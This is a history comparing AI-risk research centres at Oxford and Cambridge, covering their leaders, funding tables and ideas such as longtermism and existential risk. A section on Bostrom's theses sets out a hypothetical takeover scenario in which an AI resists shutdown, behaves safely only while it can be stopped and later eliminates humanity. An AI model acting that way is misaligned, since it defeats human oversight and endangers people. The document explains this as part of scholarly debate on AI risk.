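# The leaders of Oxford's and Cambridge's AI-risk centres compared: funding, ideas and influence

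## Six centres, their leaders and their first money, 2005–2016

Between 2005 and 2023, academics at Oxford and Cambridge founded six research centres that worked at least partly on what advanced artificial intelligence could do to humanity. Four began at Oxford and two at Cambridge. They were small. The oldest, the Future of Humanity Institute under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had around 40 staff at its largest. But their researchers coined much of the field's vocabulary, and some later took jobs in AI companies and governments. Philosophers ran most of the early centres. Later directors include an economist, a historian, two political scientists and a specialist in machine learning.

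| Centre | Founded | Home | Leaders, in order | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Nick Bostrom (2005–2024) | Closed April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 2018 | University of Oxford | Hilary Greaves (2017–2022), then Eva Vivalt | Closed July 2025 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018 | FHI until 2021, then independent | Allan Dafoe, then Ben Garfinkel | Open, in London |
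| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) | 2023 | Oxford Martin School | Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, jointly | Open |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | University of Cambridge | Founders Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (first executive director); Matthew Connelly (from July 2023); S.M. Amadae (from March 2025) | Open |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) | 2016 | University of Cambridge | Huw Price, then Stephen Cave | Open |

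Some of the founding dates depend on what is counted as the founding. GovAI dates itself to 2018, when Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, set it up within FHI. It succeeded a 2017 FHI programme and a 2016 Yale research group. Garfinkel's introduction to GovAI's annual report for 2025 said ten years had passed since the founding, which fits only the Yale group. The Global Priorities Institute also gives 2018 as its founding date, though the EA Forum lists Greaves as its director from 2017.

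CSER's leadership has changed more recently than most lists suggest. CSER (2023) announced Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, as director from that July. Connelly then left for a vice-deanship at Columbia, and CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised a one-year post that could become permanent only if a new master's course succeeded. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki who works on nuclear war, arrived in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's profile *Sonja Amadae*. The institute has housed both Cambridge centres since 2023. Cave, a former diplomat, co-directs it and is CFI's academic director, while Rachel Adams is CFI's executive director, according to the institute's staff list, *People*.

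### The ideas they shared

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A war that killed most people would not count if civilisation recovered, but a permanent worldwide tyranny might, even if everyone survived.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. "Strong longtermism" holds that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Longtermists have reason to worry about existential risk, since extinction would mean the loss of every future generation as well as the present one. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun largely in Oxford, that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The name also covers the charities and donors around it. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at FHI, was one of the movement's founders.

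AI alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. AI governance is the study and design of the laws, norms, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. FHI took up alignment first and added governance once its staff concluded that a technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would still have to get developers to adopt it.

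### The Future of Humanity Institute and James Martin

FHI began with money from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who had become a futurist and then a philanthropist. Bostrom had met him in the early 2000s, and learned from another Oxford philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin meant to pay for research on the future at the university. Bostrom made the case for such an institute to Oxford's development office. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, also recounts the institute's legend that Oxford seated the two men side by side at a dinner for large donors. In 2005 Martin gave the university over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years.

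The money came through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift supported. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, remembers Martin as an advocate who spoke up for FHI on visits to Oxford and followed its research. In the institute's final report, Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, sets out the main sources of its income up to 2016:

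| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, supplementing that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Other private donors | before 2016 | £760,000 |

These sums add up to £4.385 million. The School's two grants account for £2.5 million (57%), Amlin for £900,000 (21%) and the two lines of private giving for £985,000 (22%). Sandberg rounds the split to 60% from the School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. Counting the £225,000 as part of the School's programme instead of private giving changes the shares to 62%, 21% and 17%, which round to the same figures.

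The 60/20/20 split, however, omits a European Union grant of 2006–2008 and $1.8 million in AI-safety grants that FHI's researchers won in 2015. The 2015 grants were worth about £1.2 million at that year's exchange rate, more than Amlin paid in total. The split is therefore best read as describing FHI's core income.

For years that income was small. Apart from Bostrom, the early FHI had three salaried researchers, who needed academic grants to keep going. Their first large project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of improving human mental abilities, which FHI ran with Savulescu's colleagues at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The staff wrote what the grant required and spent their remaining time on the questions they cared about more. From November 2005 to July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters. Sandberg concedes that a fair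 amount of this may have served the grants more than the institute's purpose. The need for conventional papers also affected hiring, because outside academics sat on the appointment panels.

Sandberg reproduces a complaint from the time that without unrestricted money "we have to chase academic funding pots". It was part of an appeal to private donors, so it is probably somewhat exaggerated. Human enhancement also interested Bostrom and Sandberg in its own right, not just as a way to get EU funding. Still, the institute moved towards catastrophic risk and AI as that work wound down from about 2010, which suggests that its staff saw a difference between the work they could get funded and the work they thought most important.

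Amlin's money, one fifth of FHI's core income, paid for a project on systemic risk in insurance. Insurers use mathematical models to estimate their exposure to hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters, and much of the industry relies on the same few. If a leading model is wrong, many firms will be wrong together, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could cause a collapse like the financial crisis of 2007–8. FHI's researchers studied the biases of people who use such models and how insurers come to share beliefs. In 2015 the project culminated in a method for scoring systemic risk. Sandberg, FHI's historian, calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and another Oxford institute took it over.

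The Martin School's conditions were looser. Its director, Ian Goldin, wanted research relevant to policy and expected each institute to be able to answer the question "so what?". That suited Bostrom's group fairly well, since they already hoped to reach people outside universities.

Money came more easily after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI-safety research, which Ough describes as the first major funding for such work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, ran the grants programme and awarded $1.8 million to FHI's researchers in the first round. FHI also won €2 million from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of academic research, for a project on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty. This academic grant did match the institute's own interests, because the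 project sought a better guide than the precautionary principle, the rule that one should avoid actions whose dangers are unknown.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, met Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, in Copenhagen, where they shared a taxi. As Price tells it in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price was struck to hear this from someone who had spent a career with computers, and later had Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College.

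The third founder, the astronomer Martin Rees, had come to the subject separately. He had been warning since the turn of the century that, for the first time in the Earth's history, a single species could determine the planet's future. In 2012 the three men started the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. The Lifeboat Foundation, which gave Tallinn an award that year, reported that the project's stated aim was to establish a research centre inside the university. The project's list of dangers included biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI, and CSER has kept that breadth.

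Tallinn's donation set up the centre, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. Price and Rees brought scientific and academic standing, which FHI had lacked at its beginning. Rees was Astronomer Royal, and Stephen Hawking joined the advisory panel. The founders used that standing openly, and in CSER's *About us* they speak of steering a small part of Cambridge's reputation and intellectual resources towards the survival of the species.

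Reputation did not bring CSER money quickly. Its next sponsors included a donor who worked in finance and a Ms Elenowitz, who managed an angel fund in New York. CSER said their gifts would pay for a year of workshops, publicity, network-building, grant-writing and fundraising, so much of the money was for raising more. The centre also applied to the European Research Council to fund a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk", but the application, though highly ranked, was rejected in the last round.

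In February 2014 the three founders were still introducing the centre to the public, in a joint lecture at Cambridge advertised by the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* (2014). The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, three years after the launch, whereas FHI had made its first hires within months of its own.

It was largely foundation money that turned CSER from a campaign into a research group. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a programme on dangers from powerful technologies, which it describes in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. Other donors followed, some after 2016. By the end of its first phase of research, the centre was thanking the Isaac Newton Trust, the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment and FLI, among others, in its *Fundraising Success*. The donors were varied, like the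 risks the centre studied, and no single patron dominates the list as the Martin School dominates FHI's accounts.

### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

CFI began in a more ordinary academic way, by winning a funding competition. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, invited proposals for new research centres and asked for "bold, disruptive thinking". According to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, the trust chose four, including a Cambridge proposal on the future of AI. The award was £10 million over ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, had developed the proposal there with help from Cambridge's research centre for the arts, humanities and social sciences.

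Price led the new centre, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning, was deputy director. Three other universities joined as partners. Bostrom led the work at Oxford, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell, a leading figure in AI, at the University of California, Berkeley. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the partners. CFI opened in October 2016.

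CFI's £10 million over ten years was funding on a new scale. It came to £1 million a year, while FHI's core income averaged about £400,000 a year between 2005 and 2016. CFI had to spread its money over four universities, but it could plan for a decade. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the centre's most important achievements would be helping to turn the field into a long-term one, where the most talented people could expect lasting careers.

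CFI's founders also gave it a broader subject than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk, including autonomous weapons and different kinds of intelligence. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes the centre's ten early projects as ranging from alignment and the fairness of machine-learning systems to democracy and the stories people tell about AI. The competition may have encouraged this breadth, since a proposal about superintelligent machines alone would have been hard for assessors new to the idea to accept.

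### The same people in both cities

The founders of the three centres knew each other well and often held posts in more than one. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the clearest case, was an administrator at FHI while CSER was taking shape, and Sandberg jokes that nobody else had ever managed to work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge. Before becoming CSER's first executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh ran FHI's research programmes on emerging technologies and on modelling catastrophic risk, according to OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. The Martin School and Amlin were funding work on those subjects, so Ó hÉigeartaigh probably learned the job on their grants.

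Bostrom directed FHI and led CFI's Oxford branch. Price helped found both Cambridge centres. The FLI grants of 2015 also paid for a Strategic AI Research Centre that Oxford and Cambridge ran together. Michael Osborne, who now leads AIGI with Trager, worked with Carl Frey in the technology programme that the Martin School funded through FHI from 2011. Their estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs became one of the programme's most cited results and, in Sandberg's view, one of its most misunderstood.

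The centres had many people in common and differed more in how they started. FHI and CSER were founded because Martin and Tallinn, who had both made their careers in computing, thought the question important and were willing to fund work on it before it was an established academic field. CFI won its money in competition with other research proposals, which gave it long-term funding and a form of academic approval that a private donor could not give. Yet the winning proposal came out of CSER, where private donors had been paying for grant-writing, and it listed Oxford, where Bostrom worked, among its partners. By the time a conventional funder backed research on the future of AI on this scale, private donors had already spent ten years funding the people who were able to apply.

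## How the leaders described the danger from AI, 2002–2026

Nick Bostrom had worked out why human extinction would matter so much before Oxford had an institute to study it. His 2002 paper defined existential risk, and *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated how much humanity could lose. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second's delay in settling the region would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

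Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose only a tiny share of the future that extinction would eliminate. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

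The calculation counts a happy life that never begins as a loss. Many people reject this, and the paper has a section on "person-affecting" views, which give weight mainly to people who exist now. On such a view speed matters more, because people alive today may die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom treated this as a side issue in 2003 but made it his main subject in 2026.

### From two theses to a takeover

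The 2003 paper did not explain why AI in particular would be dangerous. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) offered two theses that became central to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The orthogonality thesis is that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be very skilled at these and use that skill only to count grains of sand. The existence of moral truths would not refute the thesis, since a machine might plan very well without grasping them.

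The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a machine with no fear of death would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish its task.

Bostrom's example of an AI built to calculate the digits of pi shows how the theses combine:

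1. Developers make the system far better than people at planning. Its goal stays the same, because greater intelligence does not by itself bring concern for human beings.
2. More computers would produce more digits, and a shutdown would produce none. The system has reason to gather resources and prevent interference.
3. While people can still stop it, cooperating with them may be the best way to keep calculating. During this period it looks safe.
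4. If it becomes powerful enough to expect more digits with humanity gone, its reason to cooperate disappears. People might obstruct it, and their bodies and cities are made of usable matter.

*Superintelligence* added an account of how one system might repeatedly improve its own design until it had no serious rival.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open what developers are likely to build. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at FHI, defended only a narrower version, arguing in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. Bostrom thought it was probably easier to build a machine that valued only digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. But he acknowledged that the reasoning becomes much less clear when several powerful systems face each other.

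In a 2020 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ben Garfinkel, later GovAI's director, argued that even if most conceivable goals are dangerous, a dangerous AI is not necessarily likely, because engineers do not pick goals at random. They develop a system's abilities and behaviour together, and would not consider a cleaning robot finished if it wrecked the house. He added that if progress is gradual, they will see smaller failures before large ones. Garfinkel still wanted more work on the risk, but thought the classic arguments too weak to justify the confidence some people placed in them.

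This objection weakens step 1 more than the other steps. Step 3 is the best answer to it, because testing cannot correct a bad goal if the system behaves well whenever it is being tested. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers could detect such a system in time, which neither thesis settles.

### Bostrom on when to build it

Bostrom's later work gave more space to the benefits of AI. *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would give human lives meaning if AI had solved every practical problem. A 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies with shareholders from many countries should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government rules. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

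Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, went further. Critics had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive is going to die of something. The simplest version of the argument takes one line. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

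(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

Waiting might make the launch safer, so the paper also calculates the best delay:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% each year, the best delay is about nine years. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best delay is four years. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, despite the 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting would lose more lives than the reduction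 in risk would be expected to save.

More elaborate versions discount the future or account for people's aversion to risking their lives. In these versions, the best choice is often a pause of months or a few years after AGI exists but before its full release, when researchers can test the real system. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper's message as "we should go for it". That is stronger than the paper itself, which states that it advocates no particular policy and discusses at length how badly designed pauses could backfire. In *Full speed ahead*, the critic Haggstrom read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

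*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is consistent with *Astronomical Waste*, which had already conceded that a person-affecting view favours speed. But the later paper's moral assumption is extreme, because it counts extinction as only the deaths of people now alive. Someone can care less about future generations than about living people and still care whether there are any. Bostrom postponed the impersonal analysis, which, according to a note on the paper's online posting, "might never get done".

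### Strong longtermism and its arithmetic

At the Global Priorities Institute, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, turned the impersonal argument into an exact thesis. Their paper *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today. The first is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The paper counts the far future as starting about 100 years from now, and it judges an option by the good one could reasonably expect from it when deciding, whatever happens later.

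To test this, they used insecticide-treated bednets as the comparison. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimated how many people might live in the future. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, with some weight given to space settlement and conscious machines. They also give a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which applies if humanity never leaves Earth.

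For AI the calculation runs as follows. Surveys of experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1–10%, and Greaves and MacAskill cautiously take 0.1% over the coming century. They suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. The risk then falls by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. On the restricted estimate that is worth 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁵ = one billion lives, or 100 lives for each $100. (The paper gives the reduction as 0.001%, which is the same fraction: 0.00001.) Their results for other causes are much more sensitive to the size of the future:

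| Lives gained per $100 | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risk from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI beats bednets in every column, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard data exist on what AI-safety spending achieves, and the 1% is their own estimate. Even so, on the restricted figure, they could have overstated the effect by a factor of 4,000 and AI safety would still match bednets.

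David Thorstad, a philosopher at the same institute, challenged a different part of the calculation. He argued that those large futures require humanity to survive for a very long time, and that people who think the risk is high now should doubt that it will. *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which each century has value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four times as much as the present century. Removing this century's risk entirely would add only *v*, the value of a single century, because the same risk returns in the next.

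Longtermists can avoid this result if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period that leads to lasting safety. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16*v*. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the figure drops to 0.4*v*. Thorstad finds little reason to expect a short period, because new technology created the danger and there will be more new technology.

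In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applied the point to published estimates. Bostrom had argued in 2013 that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming humanity had a billion more years on Earth. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Another estimate put the cost of saving a year of life through biosecurity at $18–50. Once Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, this rose to $7,100–20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1% per century, the original estimate barely changed.

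*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that superintelligence is a danger humanity would pass through once, unlike nuclear war, which remains possible every year. A benevolent superintelligence might also remove the other risks. The author put the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5–10% and, when a reader asked where the number came from, called it a subjective judgement.

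Thorstad sets the possibility of lasting safety aside in a footnote as too large a subject for the paper, but the argument may depend on it. If the chance of lasting safety is 5%, the restricted estimate for AI falls from 100 lives per $100 to about five, still 200 times the figure for bednets. If it is one in a million, bednets save far more lives per dollar. Thorstad's models do not rule out either probability, but they show that longtermists need to defend the one they use.

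GPI published Thorstad's criticisms as working papers, along with Riley Harris's plain-language *Summary* of one of them. Greaves also became more cautious about the argument's reach. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, she and Tarsney observe that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. Those arguments leave open whether far-future effects should decide nearly all choices, or would still do so once society had invested heavily in the best longtermist projects. Greaves and Thorstad later edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Jacob Barrett; the bookseller Schweitzer Online lists the 2021 argument as the book's second chapter.

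### GovAI and AIGI: danger without the far future

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), written at FHI, starts from politics. Dafoe feared lost jobs, inequality, stronger dictatorships, unstable relations between military powers and a race in which developers would neglect safety. The agenda divides research into the technical landscape (what AI will be able to do, and when), AI politics (how governments, firms and the public will respond) and ideal governance (which institutions people would choose if they could cooperate).

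A year later Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that policymakers were missing a kind of danger. Policymakers usually thought about accidents, when a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, when somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, meaning the way AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, AI might help one country find another's nuclear submarines. Even if the software works as intended and nobody misuses it, the second country can no longer count on being able to retaliate, and may put its weapons on higher alert. A careful laboratory might avoid building Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which is an accident in these terms, but its care would not prevent this kind of change in the military balance.

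*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by AIGI's Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each government enforced them at home, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of air safety. Governments would have a reason to join because members would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries. Members might also deny those countries advanced chips.

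The plan needs the largest AI powers to take part, and it covers only civilian AI. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push development into the military, which is less open. Certification might have a similar effect if its rules became strict.

Officials can use this work without deciding whether they owe anything to people who may never exist. Submarines, trade rules and aviation inspectors are familiar to them, and much of the harm could fall on today's voters. Longtermists can also accept the work. Dafoe thought the stakes might exceed those of any other global problem, and Greaves and MacAskill list GovAI among the organisations working to reduce risks from superintelligence.

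### Cambridge: many technologies, and how people talk about them

Martin Rees was also gloomy about the century, but for different reasons. *Our Final Century* (2003) gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving it, largely because new technologies, especially in biology, would let small groups cause enormous damage by malice or mistake. CSER's broad list of dangers fits this view. The reasoning doesn't require an estimate of how many people might live in space, but it makes priorities harder to set, because a centre that studies every extreme danger still has to decide where to spend its money.

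Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the way people described AI could itself be dangerous. Their paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) separates three problems. Talk of a race can make governments suspicious and discourage cooperation, even if no race is under way. A real race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety. The winner might also hold dangerous power over everyone else. They urged researchers to describe AI as a shared project rather than a race.

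Critics could answer that companies and governments compete for money and power whatever academics call it. Ó hÉigeartaigh took up the subject again in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which questions the claim that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. The paper found little evidence that China's government had made superintelligence its goal, although American companies and politicians used the supposed race to argue against regulation. If the paper is right, talk of a race mattered because it made American strategy look like a response to China's.

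In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to end a quarrel between researchers who worried about bias and surveillance and those who worried about superintelligence. They argued that systems nobody can explain are a problem for both groups, and that rules made for today's AI will shape how governments handle later versions. The argument is persuasive about research but less so about budgets, for which the two groups still compete.

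Cave and Kanta Dihal, a scholar of literature and science at CFI, drew on about 300 works for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), which paired each hope with a fear. The hope that machines will free people from work comes with the fear of becoming obsolete, and the hope of dominating others comes with the fear that the machines will rebel. Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) traced how colonial governments and eugenicists used rankings of intelligence to justify ruling over other people. That history may explain why some audiences readily expect a more intelligent machine to take control. It does not refute Bostrom, because his argument depends on a machine's ability to plan, whether or not that ability is called intelligence.

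CSER's later directors brought expertise from outside AI. Matthew Connelly had used computers to search millions of declassified documents for *The Declassification Engine* (2023), a history of American official secrecy. S.M. Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2016) criticised game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, which American planners had applied to nuclear war. Amadae argued that game theory can teach people to behave like the selfish players in its models. Applied to AI, this argument is close to the warning about races, because governments that assume a rival will never cooperate may help make that assumption true.

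### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI in Oxford and Luke Kemp of CSER in Cambridge published *Democratising Risk*, the sharpest attack on the Oxford approach. They criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, a combination of transhumanism (the hope of using technology to surpass human limits), total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They also objected to the field's dependence on a few donors.

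Cremer and Kemp began their argument with the definition of existential risk, which includes the loss of humanity's potential, so somebody has to decide what that potential is. If it means billions of years of expansion through space, a peaceful society that chose to stay small would count as a catastrophe. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which future is best. They also thought that a small, unrepresentative group was making choices for everyone, and that its picture of the danger could encourage drastic remedies such as mass surveillance and lead people to overlook the option of not building a technology at all. They called for a wider range of methods and for the public to have a say in which risks to run.

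Some defenders replied that few researchers held all three views, and that people can oppose human extinction without being utilitarians. Greaves and MacAskill had already argued that their conclusion holds under several moral theories, including ones that give greater priority to the worst off. These replies work well against the charge that the whole field rests on one philosophy, but less well against the complaint about who decides. Bostrom's own papers illustrate why that matters. A delay of 10 million years was worthwhile for a one-percentage-point gain in safety when he counted all possible people, but when he counted only living people, even the case for a nine-year delay depended on how fast safety research was progressing.

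### The positions side by side

| Leader | Main source of danger | Moral basis | Favoured remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival | The far future in most work; people alive now in 2026 | Alignment research; later, fast development with a short pause before release |
| Greaves | AI takeover or permanent dictatorship, among other risks | Expected value of the far future | Safety research, policy and better evidence |
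| Dafoe and Garfinkel | Accidents, misuse and competition | Harms that most moral views recognise | Better institutions and research for policymakers |
| Trager | Governments that fail to regulate AI | International security | Certification of countries, backed by trade |
| Price and Rees | Powerful technologies of many kinds | Duties to present and future generations | Scientific study and public warning |
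| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Races, concentrated power and misleading stories | Safety and justice, now and later | Cooperation and more careful language |

Oxford's best-known arguments concern superintelligence and the far future, while Cambridge's concern many technologies and the societies that use them. But at Oxford, Dafoe's account of structural risks resembles Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of races more than anything in *Superintelligence*, and the most thorough criticism of longtermist arithmetic came from inside GPI. Cambridge was also no more optimistic than Oxford. Thorstad lists Rees of Cambridge among the pessimists, alongside Toby Ord of FHI. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and Rees put the chance of civilisation collapsing at one in two.

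## Large donors, effective altruism and the Oxford closures, 2017–2026

From 2017 the researchers most worried about the far future had a donor who shared their concern and had far more money to give than James Martin's school. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave FHI £1.6 million that year and £13.3 million the next. The second grant was three times FHI's core income for all of 2005–2016. According to Sandberg, the donation behind it was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

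FHI could also spend this money largely as it liked. It no longer had to study insurance models to pay salaries. It set up a team on biological risks, let researchers start their own groups, and in 2018 began paying promising young people to spend two years at the institute. Its scholarships went to doctoral students in law, zoology and clinical medicine. But FHI could not appoint anyone without the faculty, which had few administrators and later stopped most appointments, so much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent.

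### Who gave what

GPI depended on large donors from the start. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* lists GPI's seed funding as £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. Open Philanthropy added £2,065,000 for running costs in February 2023 and, by its own figures, a total of £2,395,000 in two later grants for the same purpose.

AIGI's largest known grant came from the same donor. *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), published by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records £4,251,555 over four years for technical research that could help governments and companies manage AI. That is a little over £1 million a year, about what CFI received each year from the Leverhulme Trust.

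Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of CSER, makes most of his donations for reducing existential risk through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF, which describes itself as a "virtual fund", collects applications, has them evaluated and advises donors where to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had donated to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a Californian charity that supports university research groups. The Tallinn figures below come from SFF's published list of recommended grants.

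| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6 million | Sandberg |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3 million | Sandberg |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | GPI | £2 million | EA Forum |
| 2018 | Two private donors | GPI | £2 million (pledged) | EA Forum |
| 2021 | Tallinn | FHI, through BERI | $478,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
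| 2021 | Tallinn | GovAI | $844,000 in two rounds | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2021 | Tallinn | CSER | $182,000, of which $37,000 through BERI | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | GPI | £2,065,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | GPI | £2,395,000 in two grants | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | Tallinn | GovAI | $121,000 in two rounds | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
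| 2024 | Tallinn | AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, CFI | $280,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | AIGI | £4,251,555 over four years | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | Tallinn | AIGI | $311,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | Tallinn | GovAI | $60,000, with $696,000 listed separately | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2026 | Tallinn | GovAI | $552,000, with $274,000 listed separately | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

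Open Philanthropy's grants in the table total about £25.6 million, all for Oxford. The table omits some funding, such as Open Philanthropy's support for GPI in August 2022.

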